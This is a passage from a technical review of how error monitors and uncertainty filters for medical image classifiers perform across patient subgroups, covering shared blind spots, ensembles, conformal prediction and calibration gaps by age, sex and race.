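Sahoo and colleagues defined the groups in these experiments around shortcuts, and for CheXpert-device they deliberately strengthened the shortcut. The results therefore don't show that filtering widens gaps between men and women, or between ethnic groups, to the same extent. They warn that their results are not evidence about how evenly a monitor would treat people. CelebA does include gender, but as a cue for hair colour, so it also tests a shortcut.

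Demographic gaps in the classifiers themselves do not always follow the drain pattern. In the six chest X-ray models that Sourget and colleagues tested, performance differed between age groups, but the differences by sex and race were mostly smaller. Results for Asian patients, however, were often much better or much worse than average, probably because the test set contained few of them with each disease.

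We can also expect milder effects because a demographic group normally contains both sick and healthy patients, so a classifier that is useful overall will seldom be wrong about more than half of the group. Proposition 1 then suggests that filtering should raise the group's accuracy, provided its margins are well behaved. Propositions 3 and 4 still apply, so the group may gain less than it would from the group-agnostic reference. The expectation of higher accuracy no longer holds if one counts only missed diagnoses, because the sick patients in a group all share one true label, like the patients with an effusion and no drain. A classifier can be wrong about most of them and still have good accuracy for the group as a whole.

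## Does a separately trained monitor share the classifier's blind spots?

A second-stage monitor need not use the classifier's confidence, so it may catch errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. If the classifier misses an effusion because there is no drain, a separate model might still detect the fluid. But that model may have learned the same shortcut or be less accurate for the same patients, and in either case the monitor would inherit the classifier's bias.

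### What agreement depends on

Suppose a second model reads every image and the hospital flags each case where the two models disagree. With only two possible diagnoses, an error escapes only when both models make it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express how often that happens as

P(both wrong) = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)),

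where *p* and *q* are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. They apply the formula to pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true, but it holds for any two models on a yes-or-no task. Dividing by the classifier's error rate *p* gives the monitor's missed-error rate:

*m* = *q* + *ρ*√(*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)/*p*).

The next table applies this to a made-up classifier that is wrong for 10% of patients in group A and 20% in group B.

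| Second model's error rate (A, B) | Correlation of errors (A, B) | Missed-error rate (A, B) | Error rate among accepted (A, B) | Difference, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | 0, 0 | 10%, 10% | 1.2%, 2.7% | 1.5 points |
| 10%, 20% | 0, 0 | 10%, 20% | 1.2%, 5.9% | 4.7 points |
| 10%, 20% | 0.3, 0.3 | 37%, 44% | 4.2%, 11.3% | 7.1 points |
| 10%, 20% | 0.3, 0.6 | 37%, 68% | 4.2%, 15.6% | 11.4 points |

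In the second row, the two models' errors are independent within each group, yet the monitor misses twice as large a share of errors in B as in A. It inherits the bias because the second model is also less accurate in B. In the last row, the models share more of their errors in B than in A, perhaps because both rely on a cue that fails there. The gap is then wider than the original 10 points, so the monitor amplifies the bias.

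Bias can therefore make a separate monitor less accurate for a group, or make its errors in that group coincide more often with the classifier's. Most of the routes below have both effects.

### How the bias gets through

The most obvious way for a monitor to acquire the classifier's blind spots is by training on the same data. Any model trained on the same X-rays as the classifier can learn the drain shortcut, whatever its architecture. And if the collection contains few patients from some group, every model trained on it has few examples of that group to learn from.

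Some monitors share even more with the classifier. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* describes two that take the classifier's penultimate layer as input, which is the list of numbers the network computes from an image just before classifying it. ConfidNet is a small network that uses these numbers to predict the probability the classifier gave to the true diagnosis. This probability is a better target than the classifier's confidence because it is low when the classifier is confidently wrong. The trust score uses distances between images in the same layer. It divides the distance to the nearest training image from any other class by the distance to the nearest one from the predicted class, so a high score means the image looks typical of its predicted class.

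Both methods can correct a classifier that extracts the right information but misuses it, but they cannot recover information that the penultimate layer has lost. If the layer represents the drain well and the fluid poorly, an untreated patient with an effusion will lie close to healthy patients, and the trust score for "negative" will be high. This argument rests on how the methods work, not on measured differences between patient groups. Even on overall performance, plain softmax confidence beat learned scores, among other methods, in the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues.

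Wrong reference labels are harder to notice. Suppose radiologists miss a disease more often in group B, and developers use their reports as reference labels. When the classifier misses the disease too, its answer counts as correct, and a monitor trained on those labels learns to accept similar answers. When the classifier detects a case that the radiologist missed, its answer counts as an error, and the monitor learns to flag a correct diagnosis. An evaluation that uses the same reports will not reveal either problem.

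An audit may not be able to identify the cause of a disparity afterwards. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, includes a diagnostic that attributes a disparity either to the model or to noisy labels. In 48 runs where both contributed, it attributed the disparity to the model in 21 and to the labels in 27. In another 48 runs, the model caused a disparity but the audit used an unsuitable proxy for the relevant patient attribute. The diagnostic reported no material disparity in 36 of those runs and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12.

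A monitor that learns to predict errors also needs errors to learn from, and a small group supplies few. With 5,000 patients, 250 of them in group B, and the same error rates as before, the classifier would make 475 errors in A and 50 in B. A monitor that minimises its average loss will mostly learn what errors look like in A. The same scarcity could affect PRISM, Swarup and Hiremath's cricket system. When its monitor flags a prediction, PRISM looks up the 50 most similar past cases and checks whether they support a different answer. For patients from a group with fewer than 50 past cases, some of those similar cases would have to come from other groups.

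The shortage becomes much worse if the monitor learns from predictions on the classifier's own training data. If the classifier gets only 1% of that data wrong, the 250 patients in B supply two or three errors instead of 50. Memorisation also removes the most useful examples, because a network can memorise the correct answers for a few untreated patients without learning to recognise an effusion in a new one. A monitor trained on those answers would learn to predict that the classifier handles untreated patients well.

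Swarup and Hiremath avoid this by training PRISM's error detector on out-of-fold or held-out predictions. To get out-of-fold predictions, a developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four, records its predictions on the fifth, and repeats the process until every part has been held out once. Each prediction therefore comes from a classifier that was not trained on that case. PRISM also keeps all observations from one cricket match in the same partition, because training on part of a match gives a model an unfair advantage on the rest. The medical equivalent is to keep all of a patient's scans in the same partition.

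Held-out predictions give a realistic number of errors, but they don't prevent the monitor from sharing the classifier's blind spots in other ways, because the held-out patients usually come from the same hospitals, with the same drains and the same labels.

### Five networks and a commercial haemorrhage detector

Fang and colleagues ran the most detailed medical test of a separate monitor, a five-network design they call the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM). Two of the networks are ResNets and three are DenseNets, both common architectures for image recognition. All five started from weights learned on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and were then trained separately on the same 18,370 head scans from a public competition.

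The primary classifier was an FDA-cleared product for detecting intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). Its developer has not disclosed the training data, so Fang and colleagues could not say whether it had also been trained on the competition scans. They tested the pair on 2,919 CT studies from their own institution, 45% of which showed a haemorrhage.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
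|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the classifier | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The classifier was wrong in 592 studies, or 20.3%. If a hospital accepted only the answers that all five networks supported, the error rate among accepted answers would fall to 8.5%. This strict rule would miss 138 of the 592 errors (a missed-error rate of 23%) and flag 848 of the 2,327 correct answers (a false-alarm rate of 36%). EMM is clearly informative, although the rule would send almost half of the studies for review.

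The 138 shared errors are far more than networks with independent errors would produce. If each network had independently endorsed half of the classifier's 592 errors, all five would have endorsed about one in 32, or fewer than 20. To reach 138 without any correlation, each network would have to endorse about three quarters of the classifier's errors. Fang and colleagues trained the networks independently, but that does not make the networks' errors independent. They found that the 138 studies mostly showed extremely subtle haemorrhages or features that closely resembled a haemorrhage, such as calcification.

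Most of the shared errors were missed haemorrhages. Fang and colleagues divide the 138 shared errors into 21 "positive" and 117 "negative" studies. Their counts match the test set totals only if these words refer to the classifier's answer, not the patient's condition. On that reading, the classifier missed 532 haemorrhages, and all five networks agreed with it on 117 of them. It also raised 60 false alarms, and all five agreed with it on 21.

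Fang and colleagues propose a more lenient rule than unanimity. When the classifier reports a haemorrhage, EMM warns the radiologist if no more than two of its five networks agree. When the classifier reports none, EMM warns only if all five disagree. A missed haemorrhage therefore triggers a warning only if every network detects it, so the monitor's missed-error rate for those cases must be at least 22% and is probably much higher.

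EMM's performance may differ between patients, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues used Shapley analysis, which divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it, to identify the features associated with full agreement. Among patients with a haemorrhage, the volume of blood mattered most. Among those without one, the top predictors were brain volume, patient age and image rotation.

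The age result rests on 71 studies, 43 of which the researchers chose because they contained features that mimic haemorrhage. It also measures agreement, not missed errors. Older brains are smaller and contain more calcification, which could make the classifier less accurate and the networks disagree more. If so, a good monitor should show lower agreement for older patients.

A May 2026 Stanford HAI policy brief, written by members of the EMM team, reports that subgroup analyses found differences in performance by gender, age and race. It suggests two likely causes, both described above: too few training examples for some groups, or differences between the training and test populations. But the brief gives no figures, and the main text of the 2025 preprint has no missed-error rates by patient group. These documents therefore don't show which groups EMM performs worse for, by how much, or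 whether the classifier also performs worse for those groups.

Results could also be unequal because the disease is more common in some patient groups than in others. Fang and colleagues resampled their test data to simulate prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%, and assumed that radiologists always corrected an error once warned. When the classifier reported no haemorrhage, reviewing the flagged studies improved accuracy by 3.4% at a prevalence of 30%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. At a prevalence of 5%, accuracy improved by only 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. If haemorrhage is rarer in one group, that group may therefore get more needless reviews and less benefit from a shared threshold, even when the networks perform equally well on its scans.

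### Networks that are wrong together

EMM compares an ensemble's answers with those of another model, but many monitors use only the spread within an ensemble, assuming its members will disagree when they are likely to be wrong. Hoarau (2026) proves a limit on this approach for two-class problems in *Can We Trust Our Models?*. The theorem concerns second-order models, which give a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. An ensemble is one such model because each member supplies its own probability.

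Hoarau calls such a model epistemically calibrated if

P(*Y* = 1 | *Π*(*X*) = *Ψ*) = mean of *Ψ*.

Here *Π*(*X*) is the distribution that the model gives for a case and *Ψ* is any particular distribution. Under this definition, among all cases that receive the same set of member predictions, the share that are positive equals the average of those predictions. Suppose five networks each give one scan a probability of 0.8, while for another scan four networks give 1 and the fifth gives 0. Both averages are 0.8, so if the ensemble is epistemically calibrated, 80% of scans of each kind show a haemorrhage. The theorem states that once the average is known, the spread of the predictions adds no information about the true diagnosis. This follows directly from the definition, which makes the probability of disease depend only on the average.

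Hoarau concludes that the spread of such a model cannot encode its bias, the systematic error that its members share. However, the theorem does not show that real ensembles make confident shared errors, because such errors violate the epistemic calibration it assumes. Epistemic calibration is equivalent to requiring that the variance of the members' predictions equal their average squared distance from the true frequency. If every member predicts 0.95 and only 70% of those cases are positive, the variance is zero but the squared distance is 0.0625, so the ensemble is not epistemically calibrated.

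Like ordinary calibration, the condition can hold overall but fail within a group. The networks may then all be overconfident about that group, and neither the average nor the spread of their predictions would show it.

*Position* shows how the networks in an ensemble can be wrong but disagree little. They were trained on noisy data from a made-up curve that is steep on the left and smooth on the right. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting overly complicated functions, kept them from following the steep part. They all made much the same error there, so the ensemble's spread stayed low.

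The paper explains this by splitting a model's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the networks one might have trained, and variance is how much those networks differ. Spread measures only variance, and usually only part of it, because members of a deep ensemble learn from the same data and differ only through the randomness of training. To estimate the variance that comes from the choice of training data, the researchers trained 10 networks on each of 20 freshly generated datasets. The total variance was higher than the ensemble's spread.

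Some of the bias did show up in the estimated aleatoric uncertainty. Each network also estimated how noisy the data were, and this estimate included the network's own systematic error, so it was too high on the left. A monitor that uses total uncertainty could therefore catch errors that one using spread alone would miss. This works only if the training data contain evidence of the error. It would not help with patients who are missing from the data, or whose labels are wrong in the same way as the predictions.

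Ensemble members may also differ more for some groups than for others. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2024) compared individual networks with ensembles of ten on 15 tasks. Ensembles performed better on every task, but some groups gained more than others. In judging from a photograph whether someone was 40 or older, ensembling raised accuracy by 2.2 points but widened the gap in true-positive rate between men and women by 1.7 points, because the rate rose for men and stayed about the same for women.

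The effect was much smaller on CheXpert chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise images with no abnormal finding. Ensembling raised the AUC by 0.005 and widened the gap in true-positive rate between age groups by about 0.8 points. The gaps by sex and race hardly changed. An earlier study by Ko and colleagues (2023) found only benefits from ensembling, but most of its experiments defined groups by image class, not by age, sex or race.

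Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the unequal gains to the members' predictions varying more for some groups than for others. They tested this with pictures of clothing. Inputs in one group showed the same picture twice, and inputs in the other showed two different pictures of the same type of garment. Two different pictures give networks more features to choose from, so the members' predictions varied more for that group, and only that group benefited noticeably from the ensemble.

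A disagreement score measures this same variation. If networks have learned only one cue for a group, they will tend to agree about that group whether they are right or wrong. But Schweighofer and colleagues tested the ensemble's diagnoses and did not use its disagreement to flag errors, so they do not show that a disagreement monitor misses more errors in the less varied group. Variation can also be low because the cases are easy.

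### A monitor that ignores the classifier's answer

A monitor can also score the image alone, without labels or access to the classifier. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, use a separate network, RAD-DINO, which converts a chest X-ray into 768 numbers. They rotate each X-ray by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions, measure how far the numbers move each time, and add up the four distances, so a high score means that small rotations change the network's representation of the image a lot.

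The score was tested on 42,918 images from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection, with three classifiers and four diseases. The classifiers missed more disease in the least stable quartile of images. For pneumothorax, the classifier built on RAD-DINO found 83% of cases in the most stable quartile and 54% in the least stable, even after resampling to equalise prevalence. The other two classifiers use different networks and showed a similar drop, so the score detects more than RAD-DINO's own weaknesses.

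The least stable quartile also had the highest average confidence, and Shu and colleagues conclude that the score exposes overconfident failures. But in their own breakdown for the same classifier and disease, the high average comes from the many patients without a pneumothorax, not from the patients the classifier missed. Average confidence rose from 0.77 to 0.90 among patients without a pneumothorax, but fell from 0.82 to 0.78 among patients with one.

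The AUC, meanwhile, rose from 0.84 to 0.89, so the classifier was better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in the quartile where it missed the most disease. This can happen if all the scores in that quartile are lower. If sick patients score 0.4 and healthy ones 0.1, the ranking is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5, which Shu and colleagues used throughout, misses every sick patient. Much of the apparent unreliability may therefore come from the decision threshold, which a developer could lower for unstable images without sending any of them to a radiologist.

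They also claim that the score improves fairness. Patients in the least stable quartile were younger than those in the most stable (53.9 years on average versus 64.8) and more often Black (20.1% versus 14.1%) or Hispanic (9.0% versus 4.0%). Based on these shares, a hospital that flagged the whole least stable quartile would review about 24% of images from White patients, 32% from Black patients and 39% from Hispanic patients.

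Those extra reviews could be valuable if the classifier makes more errors for Black and Hispanic patients and the score finds them, but they could also be mostly false alarms. The study shows that the monitor would flag some groups more often, but it can't distinguish between these possibilities because it doesn't report the classifier's error rates by race or the monitor's missed-error and false-alarm rates.

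### How much does independence help?

There are good reasons to prefer a separate monitor. *Position* notes that methods that predict a model's loss directly, such as a second model trained on out-of-sample errors, are robust to the first model's bias. Because the second model learns from the errors themselves, it can detect a high error rate in a group of patients even when every member of an ensemble agrees about them. A monitor that uses only confidence scores cannot do this. EMM more than halved the error rate among the predictions that all its networks supported.

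However, two separate models can still make the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models on five datasets, using simple classifiers that predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly from 8.4% to 8.9%. Pairing a model with a less similar one does not help much if the second model is also less accurate.

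These figures come from language models that judge written claims, so they may not carry over to networks that read scans, but the formula still applies. In group B of the example above, with a correlation of 0.3, the monitor misses 44% of the classifier's errors. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces that to 36%. Cutting the monitor's own error rate in B from 20% to 10% reduces it to 28% if the correlation stays at 0.3. A monitor that performs well on the disadvantaged group may therefore be more useful than one that merely has a different architecture.

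Adding more networks also has limits. EMM's error detection improved up to four or five networks, then began to level off on some measures. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine language-model judges carries only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Separate data should help more than separate architectures, but how much depends on how different the data are. In a second test, Fang and colleagues trained an open-source haemorrhage detector on half of the competition scans and EMM on the other half, to imitate a vendor and a hospital with different datasets. Both halves came from the same collection and had the same kind of labels. If a group is underrepresented or badly labelled in the collection, it will be in both halves too. To reduce the resulting errors, the monitor would need data from hospitals that treat more patients from that group,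 or labels from a more reliable source than the classifier's.

Even then, the monitor may work less well for patients unlike those in its training data. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on the datasets it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones (0.5 is chance). A monitor could similarly do worse on a patient group missing from its training data, and its average performance would not reveal this.

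## What have studies of patient subgroups found?

Few medical studies break down a monitor's performance by patient group, and their results conflict. Removing uncertain predictions narrowed the gap between patient groups in some experiments and widened it in others, sometimes with the same classifier. Nearly all of these studies tested scores computed from the classifier itself, so they provide little evidence about separate monitors.

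### Skin lesions and age

In 2023, Mehta and colleagues published the first analysis of how making a medical model fairer affects its uncertainty estimates. They trained three versions of each model. The baseline ignored patient groups, the balanced version learned from equal numbers of patients in each group, and the third used group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. To estimate uncertainty, they trained three networks and had each classify every image 20 times with dropout switched on. The uncertainty score was the entropy of the average of the 60 predictions.

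Their test checks whether the gap between groups shrinks as the monitor removes uncertain predictions. It uses the absolute size of the gap, so it doesn't show which group is worse off, and a gap that reverses direction can look unchanged.

The skin-lesion experiment used ISIC 2019, a public collection of magnified skin photographs with eight diagnoses. The comparison by age used 24,850 of the 24,947 images. The test set had 1,985 images from patients aged 60 or over and 1,985 from younger patients, with the same number of each diagnosis in both groups.

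| Model | Training images | Accuracy, 60 and over | Accuracy, under 60 | Gap before filtering | Overall gap as filtering increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18,850 | 78.7% | 76.8% | 1.9 points | Shrank |
| Balanced | 8,332 | 77.3% | 76.7% | 0.6 points | Grew |
| Group DRO | 18,850 | 79.6% | 78.4% | 1.2 points | Grew marginally |

With the baseline model, filtering raised accuracy in both age groups and narrowed the gap between them, which counts as mitigation. The balanced model started with a smaller gap. Filtering also raised its accuracy in both groups, but more in one than the other, so the monitor amplified the difference. With group DRO, the gap shrank for some common diagnoses but grew slightly for rare ones and overall.

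However, these overall gaps are small. A gap of 1.9 points corresponds to 38 images and has a standard error of about 1.3 points from sampling alone. The ranking of the three models by overall gap could therefore easily be due to chance, and the paper's tables have no confidence intervals.

The melanoma result is more convincing. The baseline recognised 75.1% of melanomas in older patients and 64.6% in younger ones, with 554 test images in each group. The overall gap was small because it recognised more of the younger patients' moles (91.4% against 86.0%). Moles made up 76% of the younger group's training images and only 21% of the older group's, so the classifier may have learned to call a lesion a mole if the skin looked young. A young patient with a melanoma would then be like a patient with an effusion and no drain. Yet filtering narrowed the melanoma gap and raised accuracy in both age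 groups, so the baseline was evidently less confident about many of the melanomas it missed.

Balancing the training data almost removed the melanoma gap before any filtering (75.1% against 74.4%). But Mehta and colleagues balanced the groups by discarding images, which left less than half of the training set. Accuracy on squamous cell carcinoma fell from 83% to 17% in older patients and from 54% to 21% in younger ones. The balanced models for the other two tasks also had far less data than the baselines. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of balance from that of a smaller training set, which could by itself make uncertainty estimates worse.

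Results for rare diagnoses are weak evidence because they come from so few images. With the balanced model, filtering lowered one group's accuracy on dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, but the test set had only 24 dermatofibroma images per group, so each image accounted for about four percentage points.

The team repeated the experiment by sex and described the results as similar. The baseline was right for 83.0% of both women and men, so there was no overall gap for a monitor to narrow. There was a gap for melanoma, where the baseline was right for 65.3% of women and 73.9% of men.

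### Tumour outlines and Alzheimer's scores

Mehta and colleagues compared brain scans from 206 patients with large tumours and 54 with small ones, all from the BraTS collection. The model outlines the tumour in three dimensions, and the Dice score measures how well its outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 to 100. The baseline's score for the whole tumour was 90.3 in patients with large tumours and 87.0 in those with small ones, but its scores for the enhancing part, which takes up contrast dye, were 81.8 and 56.1.

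In this task, the monitor removes uncertain voxels (three-dimensional pixels) instead of whole patients. For the whole tumour, filtering raised the Dice score and narrowed the gap between groups under the baseline and group DRO. The balanced model started with a smaller gap, but filtering widened it. The test set had only 20 scans per group.

The QU-BraTS score, a second measure in the paper's appendix, ranks the models differently. It combines the Dice score with the shares of correctly labelled tumour and non-tumour voxels that the monitor removes, which amount to false-alarm rates. For the enhancing part, the gap between large and small tumours on this score was 7.9 points for the baseline, 16.2 for group DRO and 0.9 for the balanced model. The balanced model's gap was small because its monitor did about equally poorly on both groups, scoring 71.1 and 71.9 against the baseline's 82.9 and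 75.1. A hospital that chose a monitor only for its small gap would therefore pick one that did worse than the baseline on both groups.

For Alzheimer's disease, the model estimated two cognitive test scores, ADAS-13 and MMSE, from brain scans of 865 patients. The team compared patients under 70 with older ones.

| Model | ADAS-13 error (under 70, 70 and over) | Gap as filtering increased | MMSE error (under 70, 70 and over) | Gap as filtering increased |
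|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.68, 8.18 | Did not shrink | 2.37, 2.21 | Shrank |
| Balanced | 10.57, 8.84 | Grew | 2.57, 2.41 | Grew |
| Group DRO | 9.12, 8.10 | Shrank | 2.19, 2.23 | Shrank |

Group DRO did best in this task, with lower error in nearly every comparison and a gap that shrank as the monitor removed uncertain predictions. It had no such advantage on skin lesions, so the result may not carry over to other tasks. For the baseline, filtering helped with only one of the two test scores, even though a single network produced both from the same scans.

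The choice of groups probably makes the gaps look larger than usual. Mehta and colleagues first split the brain scans by imaging centre, found almost no gap, and switched to tumour size because it was known to produce a gap. They also set the age cut-off at 70 because the gap was clear there. Choosing groups this way is reasonable for studying how a monitor responds to a gap, but it doesn't show how often gaps occur.

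### Mammograms, by race and scanner

Before 2023, researchers had studied how uncertainty-based filtering affects different racial groups, though not with fairness-trained models. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, trained a network to rate breast density in four categories on about 108,000 mammograms from 33 clinical sites. They measured the network's agreement with radiologists using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The network classified each image 100 times with dropout turned on, and the team compared four uncertainty scores calculated from the results.

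As the monitor excluded more cases, overall kappa rose from 0.646 to 0.682. The next table shows the average difference in kappa between pairs of groups when 1% and 25% of cases were excluded.

| Uncertainty score | Race gap, 1% → 25% excluded | Scanner gap, 1% → 25% excluded |
|---|---|---|
| One minus softmax confidence | 0.041 → 0.059 | 0.064 → 0.082 |
| Variance across repetitions | 0.037 → 0.047 | 0.061 → 0.040 |
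| Entropy | 0.040 → 0.056 | 0.063 → 0.071 |
| Bhattacharyya coefficient (overlap between the top two classes) | 0.038 → 0.062 | 0.061 → 0.078 |

All four scores widened the race gap. Variance across repetitions widened it least, and was the only score that narrowed the gap between scanners. Overall agreement differed little among the four, so a hospital that looked only at that measure would have had little reason to prefer one.

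The network performed worst on Hispanic patients, with agreement of 0.573 against 0.647 for White patients, but its average softmax uncertainty was almost the same for the two groups (0.285 and 0.287). A softmax monitor would therefore have been little more likely to exclude Hispanic patients than White patients. Variance was higher for Hispanic patients than for any other group, which may be why using variance as the monitor widened the race gap least.

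Some of the widening in the race gaps could be noise. White patients made up 81% of the data, Asian patients 1.8% and the "other" group 0.7%, yet the average gap weights every pair of groups equally. Removing cases also increases random differences, but removing a quarter of the cases should increase them by only about 15%, and the race gaps grew by 27% to 63%. The increase under variance was about as large as the variation between training runs, so it is the least certain of the four. The paper doesn't report each group's kappa after filtering, so it is unclear whether agreement fell for any group or just rose less.

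*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) introduces MedCertAIn, which predicts whether a hospital patient's condition will worsen, and compares it with an earlier model that gives no uncertainty estimate of its own. The main measure is selective AUC, which summarises how well a model ranks patients as it withholds its most uncertain predictions. Selective AUC rose from 0.559 with the earlier model to 0.723 with MedCertAIn for patients aged 18 to 45, from 0.554 to 0.730 for those aged 45 to 60, and from 0.631 to 0.863 for those over 60.

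Every age group gained, but the oldest, which was already ahead, gained most, and the gap between the best and worst groups grew from 0.077 to 0.140. For patients over 60, MedCertAIn's selective AUC was higher than its ordinary AUC of 0.832. For the two younger groups, it was lower than the ordinary AUCs of 0.824 and 0.811, so withholding predictions appears to have improved the ranking only for the oldest patients. This doesn't prove that younger patients received more wrong predictions, because withholding cases changes the mix of patients who remain, which can lower AUC even when the error rate also falls.

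### Do prediction sets work equally well for everyone?

A patient group can be worse off under conformal prediction because its prediction sets contain the true diagnosis less often or are too large to help a doctor.

Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, found that making coverage (how often the set of predicted diagnoses includes the correct one) more equal between groups can make set sizes less equal. They used 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, grouped by the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour. With one cut-off for all patients and a coverage target of 70%, coverage differed by an average of 4.8 percentage points between skin types. Separate cut-offs for each skin type reduced this to 3.1 points, but the average difference in set size rose from 8 diagnoses to 44. At a target of 90%, coverage was already fairly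 even, and separate cut-offs did not improve it (the average difference was 2.2 points before and 2.5 after), but the difference in set size still rose from 3.7 diagnoses to 10.

With separate cut-offs, the lightest and darkest skin types had the largest sets. The researchers suggest this is because the lightest type had more malignant lesions, while the darkest made up only about 4% of the data. Larger sets accurately reflect that a classifier works less well for a group, but a list of dozens of possible diagnoses is of little use to a doctor.

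In the September 2026 study *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, the fairly stable coverage mentioned earlier applies mainly to photographs of mouth lesions. On skin lesions from the ISIC collection, coverage was somewhat lower for patients over 60 than for younger ones, and lower for lesions on the head and neck than for those on the torso.

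Coverage varied much more by diagnosis than by sex or age. Overall coverage on skin lesions was 89.9%, above the 80% target, but it was 95.8% for lesions labelled "unknown", 77.4% for melanoma, and about 68% for actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch) and benign keratosis. In the mouth data, sets from a classifier trained only on real images contained the true diagnosis for 15 of the 34 oral cancers (44%).

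Studies of other data also find that uncertainty estimates can be less reliable for clinical groups than the average suggests. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) predicts how the volume of brain structures will change, and puts a band around each prediction that should contain the true course. When all patients had bands of the same width, the bands for the volume of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles missed the true course too often in groups defined by diagnosis or by APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Calibrating by group corrected this by widening the bands for these patients.

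*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found a similar problem in predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease. Standard conformal prediction, calibrated separately in each fold of the data, missed its coverage target in 44% of high-risk subgroups. With a group-based correction, average coverage in clinical-risk subgroups reached about 90%, but the prediction bands were 17% wider than the standard ones for one model and 48% wider for another. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* reports that on MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, standard prediction sets reached the overall 90% target but had lower coverage in several clinically important groups.

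### Calibration differs more by age than by sex

If a classifier is overconfident about one group, a shared confidence threshold will tend to accept more of that group's errors. *Mitigating Calibration Bias Without Fixed Attribute Grouping for Improved Fairness* (Shui, Szeto and colleagues, 2023) and *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness* (Shen, Szeto and colleagues) both measured the size of this problem and then developed corrections for it.

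Shui and colleagues studied a skin lesion classifier and a model that predicts new brain lesions in patients with multiple sclerosis. A calibration error of 0.2 means confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average.

| Task | Groups | Calibration error before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 60 and under, over 60 | 0.089, 0.204 |
| Skin lesions | The two sexes | 0.130, 0.097 |
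| Multiple sclerosis | Under 50, 50 and over | 0.169, 0.300 |
| Multiple sclerosis | Women, men | 0.177, 0.177 |
| Multiple sclerosis | Lesion volume up to 2 ml, over 2 ml | 0.262, 0.169 |
| Multiple sclerosis | No active lesions, some active lesions | 0.239, 0.124 |

In multiple sclerosis, the model was less accurate and less calibrated for older patients, and it was markedly overconfident when it was wrong about them. It also had higher calibration error for patients with few signs of disease on their current scan. These patients can still develop new lesions, and a confident prediction of no new lesions would be most misleading for those who do.

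Better diagnostic performance for a group did not always come with lower calibration error. In the skin-lesion data, the classifier scored higher for older patients than for younger ones (0.71 versus 0.65) on a measure that gives every diagnosis equal weight, but its calibration error was more than twice as high for older patients. A developer who checked only diagnostic performance could conclude that the classifier served older patients well.

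Shen and colleagues also found larger calibration gaps by age than by sex in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They showed the model four example cases and then asked it to diagnose glaucoma from eye photographs, cancer from skin images and pleural effusion from chest X-rays. The calibration gap between women and men was about 5 percentage points in each task. The gap between patients under 60 and older patients was 19 points for eye photographs, 30 for skin images and 23 for chest X-rays. Newer models may have smaller gaps, but the age gap was larger for all three kinds of image, which suggests that age deserves at least as much attention as sex.

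Calibration error is hard to measure in small groups. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) warns that calibration audits must account for large differences in group size. Suppose a model is 80% confident about every patient and is perfectly calibrated. If we divide 400 patients into ten bins, chance alone produces an average calibration error of about 0.05. With 40 patients, the error rises to about 0.16. The multiple sclerosis test set had roughly 180 patients, and the overall results were close to those of the under-50s, which suggests that the older group was small. Some of that group's high calibration error may therefore be an artefact of its size.

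Language models that answer written questions can be tested more cleanly, because researchers can change the patient's description while keeping the medical problem the same. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, tested nine models this way on 2,364 medical questions. Describing the patient as homosexual consistently lowered accuracy, and combining sexual orientation with religion affected calibration in ways that the separate effects did not predict. Differences in disease or image quality can't explain these results. Such tests are still uncommon. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) calls its own lack of calibration results by subgroup the most important gap between its evaluation and a system ready for use.

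### Why the findings differ

The table below brings the medical results together. "Narrower" and "wider" describe the gap between groups as the monitor removes more uncertain predictions.

| Study | Task and groups | Monitor or measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | Skin lesions, age | Entropy, ensemble with dropout | Baseline: narrower. Balanced: wider. Group DRO: mixed |
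| Mehta and colleagues | Whole brain tumour, tumour size | Entropy, ensemble with dropout | Baseline and group DRO: narrower. Balanced: wider |
| Mehta and colleagues | Alzheimer's scores, age | Variance, ensemble with dropout | Baseline: mixed. Balanced: wider. Group DRO: narrower |
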